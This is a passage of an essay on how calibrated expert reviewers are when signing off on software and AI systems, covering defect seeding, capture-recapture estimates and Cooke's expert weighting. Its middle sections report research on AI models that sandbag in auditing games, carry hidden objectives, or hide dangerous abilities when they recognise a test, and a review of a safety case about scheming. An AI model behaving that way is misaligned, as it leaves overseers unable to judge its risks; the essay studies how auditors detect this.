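Even the correct verdict on Oak came partly from a mistake. Oak was hiding its abilities only on a set of computer-security challenges. The auditors put the probability that it was hiding them there at 75%, but gave 92% for a set of general reasoning tasks on which it was doing its best. In the second phase, they lowered their overall probability for Oak to 49%, which made their one correct verdict wrong. They had run out of time to try their new training method on the security challenges, where it would probably have exposed Oak.

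The new method was to train a model on a single correct answer and see whether its scores jumped. This clearly exposed Cedar, but some honest models also improved, including Baobab, which gained 10 percentage points on one test. The auditors took Baobab's gain as a sign of sandbagging and remained 92% sure that the model was underperforming on purpose.

The auditors also had good evidence against Cedar in the first phase. One of their methods detected patterns in a model's internal activity associated with deception, and Cedar's readings were high on many tasks. The auditors didn't trust this method enough to act on it because it had produced confusing results on other models and they couldn't establish how often it was wrong. They relied mainly on how the models' scores changed under different instructions, which turned out to be misleading. If they had known the error rates of both methods,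 they could have given more weight to the better one.

They also overestimated Yew's capabilities. They found it suspicious when Yew repeated commands that had already failed, but it did so only because it was a weak model.

In an easier practice round, the auditors had caught one of two sandbagging models, become moderately suspicious of the other and made no false accusations. An auditor's record on easy cases may therefore be a poor guide to performance on hard ones. The final game was deliberately hard because the other team was trying to fool the auditors. Taylor and colleagues compare that team to a malicious developer and note that models that learn to sandbag by accident might be easier to catch.

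### Auditors who found a hidden objective

Auditors did better in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues. Four teams investigated a model that the researchers had trained to pursue an undisclosed objective, and three identified the objective. Those three could examine the model's internal workings and search its training data, while the fourth could only send the model questions and read its answers.

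These teams could search the training data, which the sandbagging auditors never had. Searching it is a little like reading a program's source code, while questioning a finished model is more like testing a program from outside. The comparison isn't exact, because nobody can work out how a model will behave just by reading its training data. But it fits the NASA experiment, in which programmers who read the code judged their own coverage more accurately than those who only tested it.

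The task was also easier because all four teams had the same model, which did have a hidden objective, so no team could wrongly accuse an honest model. In the sandbagging game, three of the five models were honest, and the auditors at first suspected all three. Taylor and colleagues included honest models so that such false accusations were possible. Their game is closer to the real decision, because someone who signs off on an AI system doesn't know whether there is anything to find. The three teams' success is better evidence that experts with enough access can explain a problem than that they can recognise when there isn't one.

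### Reviewing a safety case

Experts can also review the argument that a system is safe without testing the system themselves. Barrett and colleagues did this with a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Google DeepMind had published the safety case, in which it argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, or secretly working against its developers' intentions. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months in total.

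DeepMind argued that a scheming model would need both situational awareness (an understanding of its own circumstances, such as whether it is being tested) and the stealth of a highly skilled human to cause severe harm. Tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these, so DeepMind concluded that it couldn't cause such harm.

The reviewers challenged the first step with two real accidents. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Both accidents required only access to an important system and a failure of ordinary controls, not stealth. CrowdStrike is the better example because the reviewers defined severe financial harm as losses of more than $1 billion, and Knight Capital lost less than that.

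The reviewers also judged that DeepMind's tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model performed poorly on the tested tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it would lack the same abilities in use. They chose not to quantify this support because the numbers would have been too subjective.

Other gaps concerned what the safety case covered. DeepMind didn't define "severe harm", and the reviewers couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They were also unsure whether DeepMind had used the document to decide on release or had published it only as research, in which case some of the gaps matter less.

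Barrett and colleagues credit their structured method, in which reviewers check each claim, look for counterexamples and build opposing arguments, for the concerns their review raised. But according to an appendix, team members, particularly the more experienced ones, had already noticed many of these concerns when they first read the safety case on their own. The team had studied the method the week before, which may have helped. Having a second group review the same document without the method would show how much it added.

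The review is good evidence that outside experts can find gaps in a safety argument. It doesn't measure the reviewers' calibration, because they gave no probabilities and there was no list of known flaws to compare with their findings. Nobody knows how many gaps they missed or how many of the ones they found would have led to harm.

### How far the comparison with code holds

The lesson from code review that a clean result means little after a weak search also applies to AI systems. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises AI safety cases that treat a system as safe because its developer found nothing wrong at release. It points out that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and that tests are only one part of the evidence. It also warns of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a document for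 approving a decision and does little to reduce the risk.

What reviewers are looking for probably matters too, as it did in the code review experiments on security. Barrett's team set out to show that the system was unsafe. An expert whose job is to confirm that a release can go ahead might read the same evidence less critically.

AI systems are harder to sign off on than ordinary code. Programmers can usually agree that a function is defective if it ignores refunds it should subtract, because they have a specification, or at least a shared idea of what the function is for. Experts have no comparable specification for "severe harm", so two who disagree about whether a model is safe may only be using different definitions.

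There are also very few cases to learn from. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, so it will produce at most about 20 in five years. If experts accepted a 5% risk of catastrophe with each report, there would still be a 36% chance of no catastrophe across all 20. Five years without a catastrophe would therefore do little to distinguish experts who accept a 5% risk each time from experts who accept almost none. The annual audits in Illinois will add cases slowly, and they will help with calibration only if auditors state judgements that someone can later check.

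A bug usually becomes apparent when a program gives a wrong result, but experts who sign off on an AI system may learn late, or never, whether their judgment was correct. One of the dangers covered by Anthropic's policy is sabotage by an AI model that makes a later catastrophe more likely. If the catastrophe happened years later, tracing it to one model or to the people who approved it might be impossible. Nobody would know from the absence of a catastrophe whether the experts had judged the model correctly or had been lucky.

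An AI model may also behave differently during a test than in normal use. Ordinary software can do this, as Volkswagen's emissions software did, but only if a programmer makes it do so. Suppose that 10% of models have a dangerous ability, and that a test detects it 90% of the time and never raises a false alarm. A model that passes has about a 1% chance of being dangerous. If half of the dangerous models recognise the test and always hide their ability, the chance rises to about 6%. An auditor who didn't know about the hiding would be far too confident, even after running the test perfectly.

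But AI auditors often have much more time than code reviewers, and can run the same model thousands of times or study its internal activity. These advantages might make up for some of the difficulties. They were not enough in the sandbagging game, though the auditors there would probably have done better with more time for training.

### Why experts are still needed

Developers have to decide whether to release a system even when no good test exists. Tests can stop being informative, as Anthropic's did, and new ones take time to build. The frequency of problems in earlier models doesn't help much either, because a model with new abilities may create new risks. If developers ignored expert judgement, they would still have to decide, but with less information.

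Experts have also found specific problems that a fixed set of tests would have missed. METR spotted the miscounted survey answer, for example, and Barrett's team thought of accidents that needed no stealth. Other people can check these criticisms, so their value doesn't depend on how confident the reviewers felt. An overall verdict that the risk is "low" is much harder to check, and deserves less trust if outsiders can't examine the reasons for it.

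Simple changes would make such verdicts more informative. METR recommended that Anthropic survey more employees, use neutral wording, describe how much experience each person had with the model, and either add an option such as "<1% chance" or let people enter any percentage. Barrett and colleagues want developers to state their confidence in their main claim, or at least which parts of the argument they consider weakest. Experts could practise giving probabilities on AI models with known problems, as long as the rules rewarded honest numbers. The rules of the sandbagging game failed to do this, because an auditor who was 70% sure that a model was hiding something had to write at least 90% to have any chance of winning.

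## Estimating the defects a review missed

Experts who sign off on a system need some idea of what they have missed, and feeling that they have found everything doesn't give them one. Software teams can estimate coverage numerically by seeding (planting known defects) or capture-recapture (comparing what separate reviewers find). Researchers can test both methods only on material whose defects they already know.

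### Planting defects

Suppose a team plants 10 defects in a program. The reviewers don't know which defects are planted, and they find 7 of them along with 14 real ones. If they also caught 70% of the real defects, then:

estimated real defects = 14 ÷ 0.7 = 20

They have therefore missed about 6. Harlan Mills proposed this method for software testing in 1972, according to *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001).

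Ten planted defects give only a rough estimate. Reviewers who catch 7 of 10 could plausibly have a true catch rate between 35% and 93% (a 95% confidence interval), which would put the number of real defects between 15 and 40. Catching 70 of 100 would narrow that range to between 18 and 23, but few teams would want to plant 100 defects.

The method also assumes that planted defects are as hard to find as real ones. Briand and colleagues cite an objection from 1984 that planted defects are much easier to find. If reviewers catch 70% of the planted defects but only 40% of the real ones, the 14 real defects they found are out of 35, and they have missed 21 rather than the 6 the method would estimate.

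A team could make its planted defects more realistic by reusing its own past mistakes, but it can reuse only those that somebody found. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) describes a collection of one organisation's past vulnerabilities, which came from bug bounties, penetration tests (simulated attacks) and its own engineers. Each source tends to turn up some kinds of vulnerability more than others, so reviewers could do well on the collection and still miss a kind that nobody at the organisation has noticed.

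Planting defects can also make a review worse. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested language models on files with different numbers of vulnerabilities. In C code, Qwen2.5-72B found 91% of the vulnerabilities when each file had one, 55% when it had three and 39% when it had nine. The drop may be smaller in newer models, but a team that adds eight flaws to a file could cause an AI reviewer to miss a real one it would otherwise have found.

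The team might also release a planted defect by accident, either because a reviewer approved it or because nobody remembered to remove it. A planted vulnerability is as useful to an attacker as an accidental one. Planting defects in a separate copy of the code is safer, but reviewers who know they are reading a test copy may be unusually careful.

Mutation testing, a related technique, avoids this danger by changing only temporary copies of the program. A tool makes many small changes, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to", and counts how many cause a test to fail. This measures how thorough the tests are, not how good the reviewers are. As with seeding, real mistakes may not resemble the artificial ones.

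Seeding still provides information when reviewers find no real defects, which is one advantage it has over asking them to estimate their own coverage. If they caught 7 of 10 planted defects, a real defect of similar difficulty would have had about a 30% chance of escaping them.

### Using a second reviewer

In 1973, Basin used a second tester instead of planted defects. The share of one tester's defects that the other also finds serves as the catch rate. Biologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many in the next catch are already marked.

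Suppose one reviewer finds 12 defects, another finds 10, and 6 of the defects appear on both lists. The second reviewer found 6 of the first reviewer's 12, or half. If the second reviewer also found half of all the defects, the total is 20. Together they found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16, so they missed about 4.

The general formula follows from the reviewers' chances of finding a defect. Let N be the true number of defects, and let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that each reviewer finds any given one. On average, the reviewers find n₁ = Np₁ and n₂ = Np₂ defects. If they work independently, they both find m = Np₁p₂. Multiplying the two counts and dividing by the overlap cancels the unknown probabilities:

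n₁ × n₂ ÷ m = (Np₁ × Np₂) ÷ Np₁p₂ = N

In the example, this is 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20. The reviewers don't have to be equally good, but each must be as likely to find one defect as another.

The estimate is sensitive to small changes in the overlap. If both reviewers had found 5 of the same defects instead of 6, the estimated total would be 24 and the number missed would be 7. Someone therefore has to check carefully whether two differently worded reports describe the same defect. In the inspections that Briand and colleagues analysed, one defect could appear in several places in a document, so two people went through the inspectors' lists and merged the duplicates.

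### When reviewers miss the same defects

Reviewers who work separately can still find too many of the same defects, because some defects are easy for everyone to find and others are hard. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) simulated inspections of a document with 30 defects under 48 sets of conditions. In one set, each inspector had a 72% chance of finding each of 10 easy defects and an 8% chance of finding each of 20 hard ones.

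On average, each of these inspectors would find 8.8 defects, including 5.3 that both would find, and the formula would give a total of 14.6. Together they would find 12.3, so about 2 defects would seem to remain, when the true number was nearly 18. The overlap is large because both inspectors would find mostly the easy defects.

The opposite error, an estimate that is too high, occurs when reviewers divide up the work. If one looks for security flaws and the other for calculation errors, they will have few findings in common even if together they have found nearly everything.

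Two copies of the same AI model are poor independent reviewers. They have had the same training, so they tend to miss the same defects, and their reports differ only because of random variation in their output. Suppose a program has 20 defects and each copy finds 12, of which 11 are the same. The formula estimates a total of about 13, which is also the number the copies found between them, so the review looks complete even though it missed 7 defects.

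Using models from different developers may not help much. All eight models that Yang and colleagues tested on security review missed the same 23 of the 265 vulnerabilities. If the models' misses had been unrelated, the chance of all eight missing a given vulnerability would have been about 1 in 5,000, so every vulnerability would probably have been found by at least one model.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured this dependence on a task that didn't involve code. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one followed from the other. All nine disagreed with the majority of human judges on 51 of 1,000 pairs. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one pair. Kohli calculated from the correlation between the models' errors that the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones.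 When the models were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time, whereas independent votes would imply 99.99%.

The models in that experiment are now old, but better models may not make more independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated between more accurate models and between models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

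*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that even very different models need a specification to check code against, because otherwise they can't notice when the code omits a requirement. A person and a model might make a better pair than two models, but a team would have to measure how often they miss the same defects before relying on the overlap between their findings.

### Results against known totals

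Briand and colleagues tested six versions of capture-recapture on inspections by NASA software professionals. The inspectors had read requirements documents that each contained 15 to 29 known defects. These were real mistakes that people had made while writing the documents or found later in development, and the experimenters had put them back in. Because the inspectors had worked alone, the researchers could combine their reports to simulate every possible team of two to six.

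Some of the versions allow for differences between inspectors, and others allow for differences between defects. One of the latter, the jackknife, starts with the number of defects found and adds more if many of them were found by only one inspector. The table shows median errors in the estimated total:

| Method | Two inspectors | Three inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Treats all inspectors and all defects as equal | −36% | −28% |
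| Allows for better and worse inspectors | −45% | −34% |
| Jackknife, which allows for easy and hard defects | −52% | −28% |

For two inspectors, the method in the middle row is the formula given above. An error of −45% means it would typically estimate 11 defects in a document with 20. If the inspectors had already found 10, they would think they had missed only 1.

Two other versions had smaller median errors with small teams but sometimes greatly overestimated the number of defects. The worst estimate, for a team of three, was 15 times the true number. The two-inspector formula also produced no estimate for 27 of the 139 pairs, because it doesn't work when the inspectors have no findings in common.

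Briand and colleagues concluded that no version was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With four or five, they recommended the jackknife, which had a low median error with that many inspectors, although individual estimates still varied considerably. These methods are therefore unsuitable for much ordinary code review, in which only one or two people may read a change.

Because most of the estimates were too low, Briand and colleagues tried scaling up those for teams of two and three by the typical shortfall in past inspections. This brought the median error close to zero, but the shortfall varied so much between documents that some corrected estimates were still far too low and others became far too high.

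An inaccurate estimate can still lead to the right decision. El-Emam and Laitenberger give the example of inspectors who have found 20 of 30 defects at a company that requires them to find at least 57%. An estimate of 24 total defects is 20% too low, but the company would still correctly pass the document.

They therefore also counted how often the estimates in their simulation led to the right decision. The best version for two inspectors was a corrected formula by a statistician named Chapman:

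estimated total = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1

Chapman's formula gives an estimate even when reviewers find no defects in common, and it usually led to better decisions than never reinspecting a document. But that policy is easy to beat, as it was at Bosch Telecom. In the simulated inspections with 10 easy and 20 hard defects, the formula led to the right decision only 2% of the time when the requirement was 57%, while always reinspecting would have been right more than 99% of the time.

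### Learning from past inspections

Frank Padberg, a computer scientist at the University of Karlsruhe, thought these methods failed because they ignored experience. His paper *Empirical Interval Estimates for the Defect Content After an Inspection* points out that users can't tell in advance which estimates will be badly wrong. In *Using Machine Learning for Estimating the Defect Content After an Inspection*, Padberg, Ragg and Schoknecht call the standard methods "much too unreliable to be used in practice".

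They instead trained a small neural network on past inspections whose true defect totals were known. Its inputs were the number of different defects each team had found and how much the individual inspectors' counts varied. The researchers tested it on each of 16 inspections from the same NASA experiments after training it on the other 15. The network's average error was 5.3%, compared with 23.7% for capture-recapture and 35.8% for a method that fits a curve to the findings.

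This result is less impressive than it looks, because the 16 inspections covered only four documents. When the researchers left out one inspection, the network could still learn from others of the same document. Two of the documents had 28 and 30 defects, and the other two had between 15 and 18. The network estimated 29 defects for seven of the eight inspections of the first two documents, and 15 for seven of the eight inspections of the other two.

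Guessing the average total from the other inspections of the same type of document (general or NASA-specific) would have done nearly as well, with an average error of about 6%, without using the inspectors' findings. The network may have learned little more than how to tell the two types of document apart. A fairer test would have left out all inspections of the same document at once, preferably with many more documents.

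Past experience may still be useful. *An Experimental Evaluation of an Experience-Based Capture-Recapture Method in Software Code Inspections* (Runeson and Wohlin, 1998) also found that it improved the estimates in an experiment with C code. Padberg's earlier method had the further advantage of giving no estimate when the past data were too inconsistent, which is better for a manager than a precise estimate that is badly wrong. It gave no estimate for half of the NASA experiments' inspections, and its average error on the other half was 6.6%.

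Briand, El Emam and Freimut, in *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models and the Detection Profile Method*, tried to avoid extreme errors without using past inspections. They fitted a curve to the number of inspectors who found each defect, used the curve's estimate if the fit was good, and otherwise used the jackknife. This rule eliminated the extreme errors, but they had designed it using the same inspections they tested it on.

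All this evidence comes from a small number of experiments, many of which used the same NASA data. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* concluded that the field still needed practical experience with the method.

### Compared with asking the inspectors

Inspectors' own estimates are sometimes as accurate as these methods or more so. Individual developers at Bosch Telecom had a median error of zero, while the two-inspector formula had a median error of −45% on the NASA documents. These results aren't directly comparable, because the Bosch developers inspected code with a checklist and the NASA inspectors read requirements without one.

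The university experiment by Biffl and colleagues, in which team estimates beat an objective method on the same inspections, is better evidence.

The Bell Labs researchers had no known defect totals to check their capture-recapture estimates against. According to Briand and colleagues, they instead asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible, and the inspectors said they did. The formula and the inspectors' intuition gave similar answers, but both could have been too low for the same reason. A defect that is hard for everyone to find doesn't affect the overlap between inspectors' findings, and it probably doesn't affect their sense of what is missing either.

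A team could reasonably collect both kinds of estimate, since asking reviewers takes almost no effort, and treat a large disagreement as a reason to look again, though agreement would be less informative. Seeding can reveal a type of defect that all the reviewers miss, but only if the team thinks to plant one of that type.

### Counting an AI model's harmful behaviours

Capture-recapture is harder to apply to AI models because people can disagree about what counts as one defect. If one auditor reports that a chatbot flatters people about their writing, and another reports that it agrees with users' mistaken medical beliefs, these could be two defects or two examples of the same defect, a tendency to please.

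The estimate can change greatly depending on how strictly a judge matches the two auditors' findings. Suppose one auditor reports 12 harmful behaviours and the other reports 10. If a strict judge decides that 4 behaviours appear in both reports, the estimated total is 30, of which the auditors missed 12. If a more lenient judge decides that 8 appear in both, the estimated total is 15, of which they missed only 1.

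Software researchers face a milder version of this problem, and they can partly solve it by counting repairs. Yang and colleagues treated vulnerabilities as separate if developers had reported and fixed them separately, even when a single change had introduced them. Counting repairs is harder with an AI model, because retraining it to stop one behaviour can change many others.

A model can also receive an endless variety of requests, so there may be no definite number of harmful behaviours to estimate. Even a correct total would leave out how often each behaviour occurs and how much harm it does. A model with 20 minor faults could be much safer than a model with a single fault that leads it to help someone build a weapon.

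Seeding transfers better because nobody has to count the model's other faults. Researchers can train a copy of a model to behave badly in a known way and see whether auditors notice, as they did in the experiments on sandbagging and hidden objectives. They can then delete the copy, so they are unlikely to release the planted fault by mistake.

The usual worry with code is that planted faults are easier to find than accidental ones, but Taylor and colleagues noted that they may be harder to find when the fault is sandbagging.

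## Scoring reviewers on cases with known answers

Planting defects shows how many a reviewer misses. If the reviewer also gives a probability for each judgement, the same cases can show how far to trust their confidence. Any organisation that relies on sign-offs could run this test, though it needs dozens of cases to be convincing.

### Making a sign-off testable

A testable security claim specifies the version, the kind of failure and the deadline, such as "nobody will report a high-severity vulnerability in version 2.3 of the payment code within a year of release". "This system is secure" is too vague to score, because people can argue afterwards about what it meant. A testable claim should also specify how hard people will look, for example by including the company's commitment to run a bug bounty for that year, since it could otherwise come true only because nobody searched.

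The auditor then records a probability, say 90%, before anyone can know the outcome. Someone else should keep the record so that the auditor can't revise it later.

Defects can take a long time to surface, and some never do, so the organisation also mixes in cases with known answers. Some should contain a serious defect, either planted or restored from an old version. Others should be systems searched so thoroughly that a serious defect is unlikely. The test needs both kinds, because an auditor who rejected everything would get every faulty case right. The auditor shouldn't know which cases are tests or how many of them are faulty.

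Next, the organisation scores the probabilities, for instance with the Brier score, and counts approvals of sound and faulty cases separately. If a client's real systems are faulty less often than the test cases, the client needs both counts to estimate how many of the auditor's approvals of those systems would be right.

Finally, the organisation publishes the auditor's record with the sign-off. A reader might see that the auditor is 90% sure of this system and was right in 33 of 40 earlier judgements made with the same confidence. The record must include every test the auditor took, because an auditor who took ten tests and published only the best result could look well calibrated by luck.

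### How many cases a test needs

An auditor who is right 90% of the time will make two mistakes in 20 cases on average, but sometimes more by chance. The probability of at least k mistakes in n cases is:

P(k or more) = Σ C(n, j) qʲ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to j = n

Here q is the chance of a mistake on each case, and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of n. With 20 cases and a 10% chance of a mistake on each, five or more mistakes happen about 4% of the time. A client who saw five would have good reason to doubt the auditor's claim to be right 90% of the time. If the auditor were right only 70% of the time, five or more mistakes would happen about 76% of the time, so the test would usually reveal the overconfidence.

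The same calculation for other numbers of cases shows how quickly the test weakens:

| Known cases | Doubt the 90% claim after | Chance of this if the auditor is right 90% of the time | If right 80% | If right 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 mistakes | 1% | 6% | 16% |
| 20 | 5 mistakes | 4% | 37% | 76% |
| 50 | 10 mistakes | 2% | 56% | 96% |
| 100 | 16 mistakes | 4% | 87% | Over 99% |

A handful of audits is too few to show whether an auditor is well calibrated. An auditor who is right 70% of the time has a 17% chance of getting five audits in a row right, and one who is right 90% of the time has a 41% chance of getting at least one of five wrong.

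Even 20 cases are too few to confirm a claim of 90%, because an auditor who is right 80% of the time would pass the test 63% of the time. Stronger claims need even more cases. An auditor who claims 99% but is right 95% of the time has a 36% chance of getting all 20 cases right.

### Cooke's classical model

A client with several auditors also has to decide whose judgement should count most. Roger Cooke's classical model, which dates from the late 1980s, bases that decision on a test. Experts answer "seed" questions, to which the analyst knows the answers and they don't. (These seeds are questions, not planted defects.)

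*Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) describes the usual format, in which experts give three numbers for each question. An auditor might estimate how many of the 40 programs a firm reviewed last year later turned out to have a serious vulnerability. If they answer 1, 4 and 12, they are giving a 5% chance that the true number is below 1, a 50% chance that it is below 4 and a 95% chance that it is below 12.

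These three numbers create four intervals, which should contain the true answer 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Over 20 questions, a perfectly calibrated expert would expect counts of 1, 9, 9 and 1. The model measures how far the actual counts are from these:

T = 2N Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ)

N is the number of questions, sₖ is the share of answers that fell in interval k, and pₖ is the share that should have. The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance. Here are two invented experts:

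| Expert | Answers in each interval | Answers inside the expert's 90% range | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 16 of 20 | 0.62 |
| B | 4, 6, 6, 4 | 12 of 20 | 0.006 |

Experts could score well on calibration by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the model also scores informativeness, which is higher for narrower ranges. It multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight and gives no weight to anyone whose calibration falls below a cut-off. If A and B were equally informative and both passed the cut-off, A's opinion would count about 100 times as much as B's.

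### Whether weighting beats a simple average

Colson and Cooke's *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* reports that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate in 33 applications of the classical model between 2006 and 2015, which is a good reason to test experts before relying on them.

A simple average of reviewers' judgments might do just as well as one weighted by their test results. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared the two on the same 33 applications, and weighted panels had a better combined score for calibration and informativeness in 32. But the comparison used the same questions to set the weights and to judge the result. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) makes the same criticism of earlier comparisons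 and adds that their measure of success was the one the classical model uses to set its weights.

Colson and Cooke therefore also set the weights using 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest. Weighting did better in 26 of the 33 applications. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) used the same procedure and found that weighting did better in 42 of 49 applications.

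The weighted panels' advantage came from narrower ranges. On questions not used to set the weights, their average calibration score was lower, at 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weights. Cooke and colleagues consider this a modest loss for a large gain in informativeness. The tradeoff may be worse for someone signing off on a dangerous system, who mainly needs to know how bad things could plausibly get and could be misled by a range that is too narrow.

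Giving more weight to experts with high scores is only useful if those scores reflect more than luck. Cooke and colleagues tested this by randomly shuffling answers among the members of each panel. Members' performance varied far more in real panels than in shuffled ones, so some experts were consistently better than others.

Full ranges also improved single-number estimates. In one exercise, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. Their middle estimates averaged 533, while the correct answer was 200. Combining their full ranges gave a middle value close to 200, whether or not the experts were weighted equally. Across 570 estimates, averaging the experts' middle estimates produced errors 1.46 times as large as combining their ranges with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as combining them with Cooke's weights. Most of the improvement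 therefore came from asking for ranges, which is much easier than finding good test questions.

Other researchers have found less benefit from weighting experts by their scores. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams and Wilson, 2020) cites several studies in which equal weights did about as well as score-based weights or only slightly worse. Some earlier tests removed one question at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. One of these covered 40 applications and found no significant difference between the two kinds of weighting.

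Colson and Cooke argue that removing one question at a time biases the test against weighting. Suppose one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of heads and another says 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they have equal weight. If the analyst removes one tail, the first expert gets four times the second's weight, and the panel gives tails only a 32% chance when tested on the removed tail. This is a convincing objection to that kind of test, but Cooke has an obvious interest in the result because he developed the model and co-wrote both of the favourable comparisons.

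Calleo also points out that related questions provide less evidence than their number suggests. If one unexpected event affects the answers to ten questions, a well-calibrated expert can get all ten wrong. In simulations of this problem, the usual score rejected up to 68% of well-calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%. In three real applications, 18 to 21 questions provided only about as much evidence as 11 to 13 independent ones.

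The same problem could affect tests of code reviewers. Twenty planted flaws that all depend on understanding one library are a weaker test than twenty unrelated flaws. Adding more related flaws eventually stops helping. Calleo calculates that if every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of them is worth more than about 15 independent questions.

*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) also applied Cooke's weights to panels of language models. Simple averages and majority votes were competitive with weighting when all the models were strong, but weighting was more useful when some were unreliable. Test questions may therefore be most valuable for identifying the reviewers a client should ignore.

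### Whether people can learn to be calibrated

Feedback can improve calibration quickly. In *Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980), people made 200 probability judgements in each of 11 sessions and received detailed feedback after each one. Nearly all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. But *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration* (Martin and Mandel, 2025) found no improvement in two experiments, with 610 and 871 people, who judged which of two cities had more inhabitants.

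Recording probabilities may do little to improve calibration unless people also learn how they did. In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, making predictions and receiving feedback improved calibration, but making predictions alone did not significantly reduce bias.

People can also become better calibrated without getting better at recognising their mistakes. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested 70 Canadian analysts before and after a commercial course lasting three to four hours. The course reduced their overconfidence in estimating ranges, but it also made them more underconfident on true-or-false questions. They seem to have learned to be less confident in general.

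Stone and Opel (2000) found that feedback on people's performance reduced overconfidence but did not improve discrimination, while feedback about the subject matter improved discrimination but made people more overconfident. Zhai, Yang and colleagues, in *Impact of Cognitive Training on Metacognitive Abilities*, combined 46 articles on various kinds of training and found a small to medium improvement in discrimination (0.33 standard deviations), compared with 0.49 for general over- or underconfidence.

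A general course helps a reviewer only if the benefit carries over to code, and the evidence on this is mixed. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found modest improvements on several related tasks and none on two others. Babadimas, Boras and colleagues (2019), in *Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains*, asked petroleum engineering students for ranges that should contain the answer 80% of the time. After feedback, their general-knowledge ranges contained it 59% of the time, up from 42%. On petroleum questions, the figure was only about 50%, almost the same as for students who received no feedback.

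Results from forecasting are more encouraging. Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice (2023) found in *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* that under 30 minutes of general training modestly improved business students' forecasts of American football games. In *Developing expert political judgment*, less than an hour of training improved Brier scores on geopolitical questions by 6% to 11% in tournaments held over four years. That training taught people to avoid common errors in reasoning, so better calibration may explain only part of the gain.

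A promising result on whether confidence training transfers between tasks did not hold up in a later experiment. *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training* reported that people who received feedback on their confidence over eight sessions of a visual task also judged their own performance more accurately on a memory task. In *Metacognitive Improvement*, Rouy, de Gardelle and colleagues (2021) repeated a modified version of the experiment, with rewards in every session and instructions that matched the rewards, and found moderate evidence that the training had no effect. A certificate from a calibration course is therefore a poor substitute for testing an auditor on the kind of system they will approve.

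### Checking a sample at each level of confidence

A company with an AI reviewer may have thousands of judgements but only enough staff to check a few hundred. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) describes confidence-stratified auditing, which uses the AI's stated confidence to organise the checks without assuming that this confidence is accurate.

The company groups the judgements by stated confidence and checks a random sample from each group. It then multiplies the share that were right in each sample by that group's share of all judgements, and adds the results. Here is an invented example with 1,000 judgements:

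| Stated confidence | Judgements | Checked | Right | Contribution to the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | 800 | 40 | 34 (85%) | 0.80 × 85% = 68% |
| 70–89% | 150 | 40 | 24 (60%) | 0.15 × 60% = 9% |
| Below 70% | 50 | 40 | 16 (40%) | 0.05 × 40% = 2% |
| All | 1,000 | 120 | 74 | 79% |

The estimated accuracy is 79%. Dividing 74 by 120 would give 62%, which is too low because the sample contains too many low-confidence judgements. The AI is overconfident in the top group, but this doesn't bias the estimate, because the company counted how many judgements were right instead of relying on stated confidence.

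By this estimate, about 210 of the 1,000 judgements are wrong, and 120 of those are in the group with the highest confidence. A team that checked only the doubtful judgements would miss more than half of the errors.

The number of checks in each confidence group should normally be proportional to the group's size. Choi and colleagues simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 multiple-choice questions; 80.5% of the answers were right. With 200 checks, the typical error was 4.56 percentage points when every group had the same number of checks and 2.46 when the numbers were proportional. A simple random sample of 200, which ignores confidence, would typically be off by about 2.8 points. Proportional sampling therefore saved roughly 50 checks out of 250, while checking the same number in every group was less accurate than ignoring confidence.

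The method depends on knowing whether each checked judgement was right. Multiple-choice questions have an answer key, but a person checking an approved program can miss the same defect as the AI. If 80% of the approvals are right, and the checkers accept all of those and 40% of the wrong ones, they will report that 88% are right. Planted defects could help here too, by showing how often the checkers accept a faulty program so that the company could correct the estimate.

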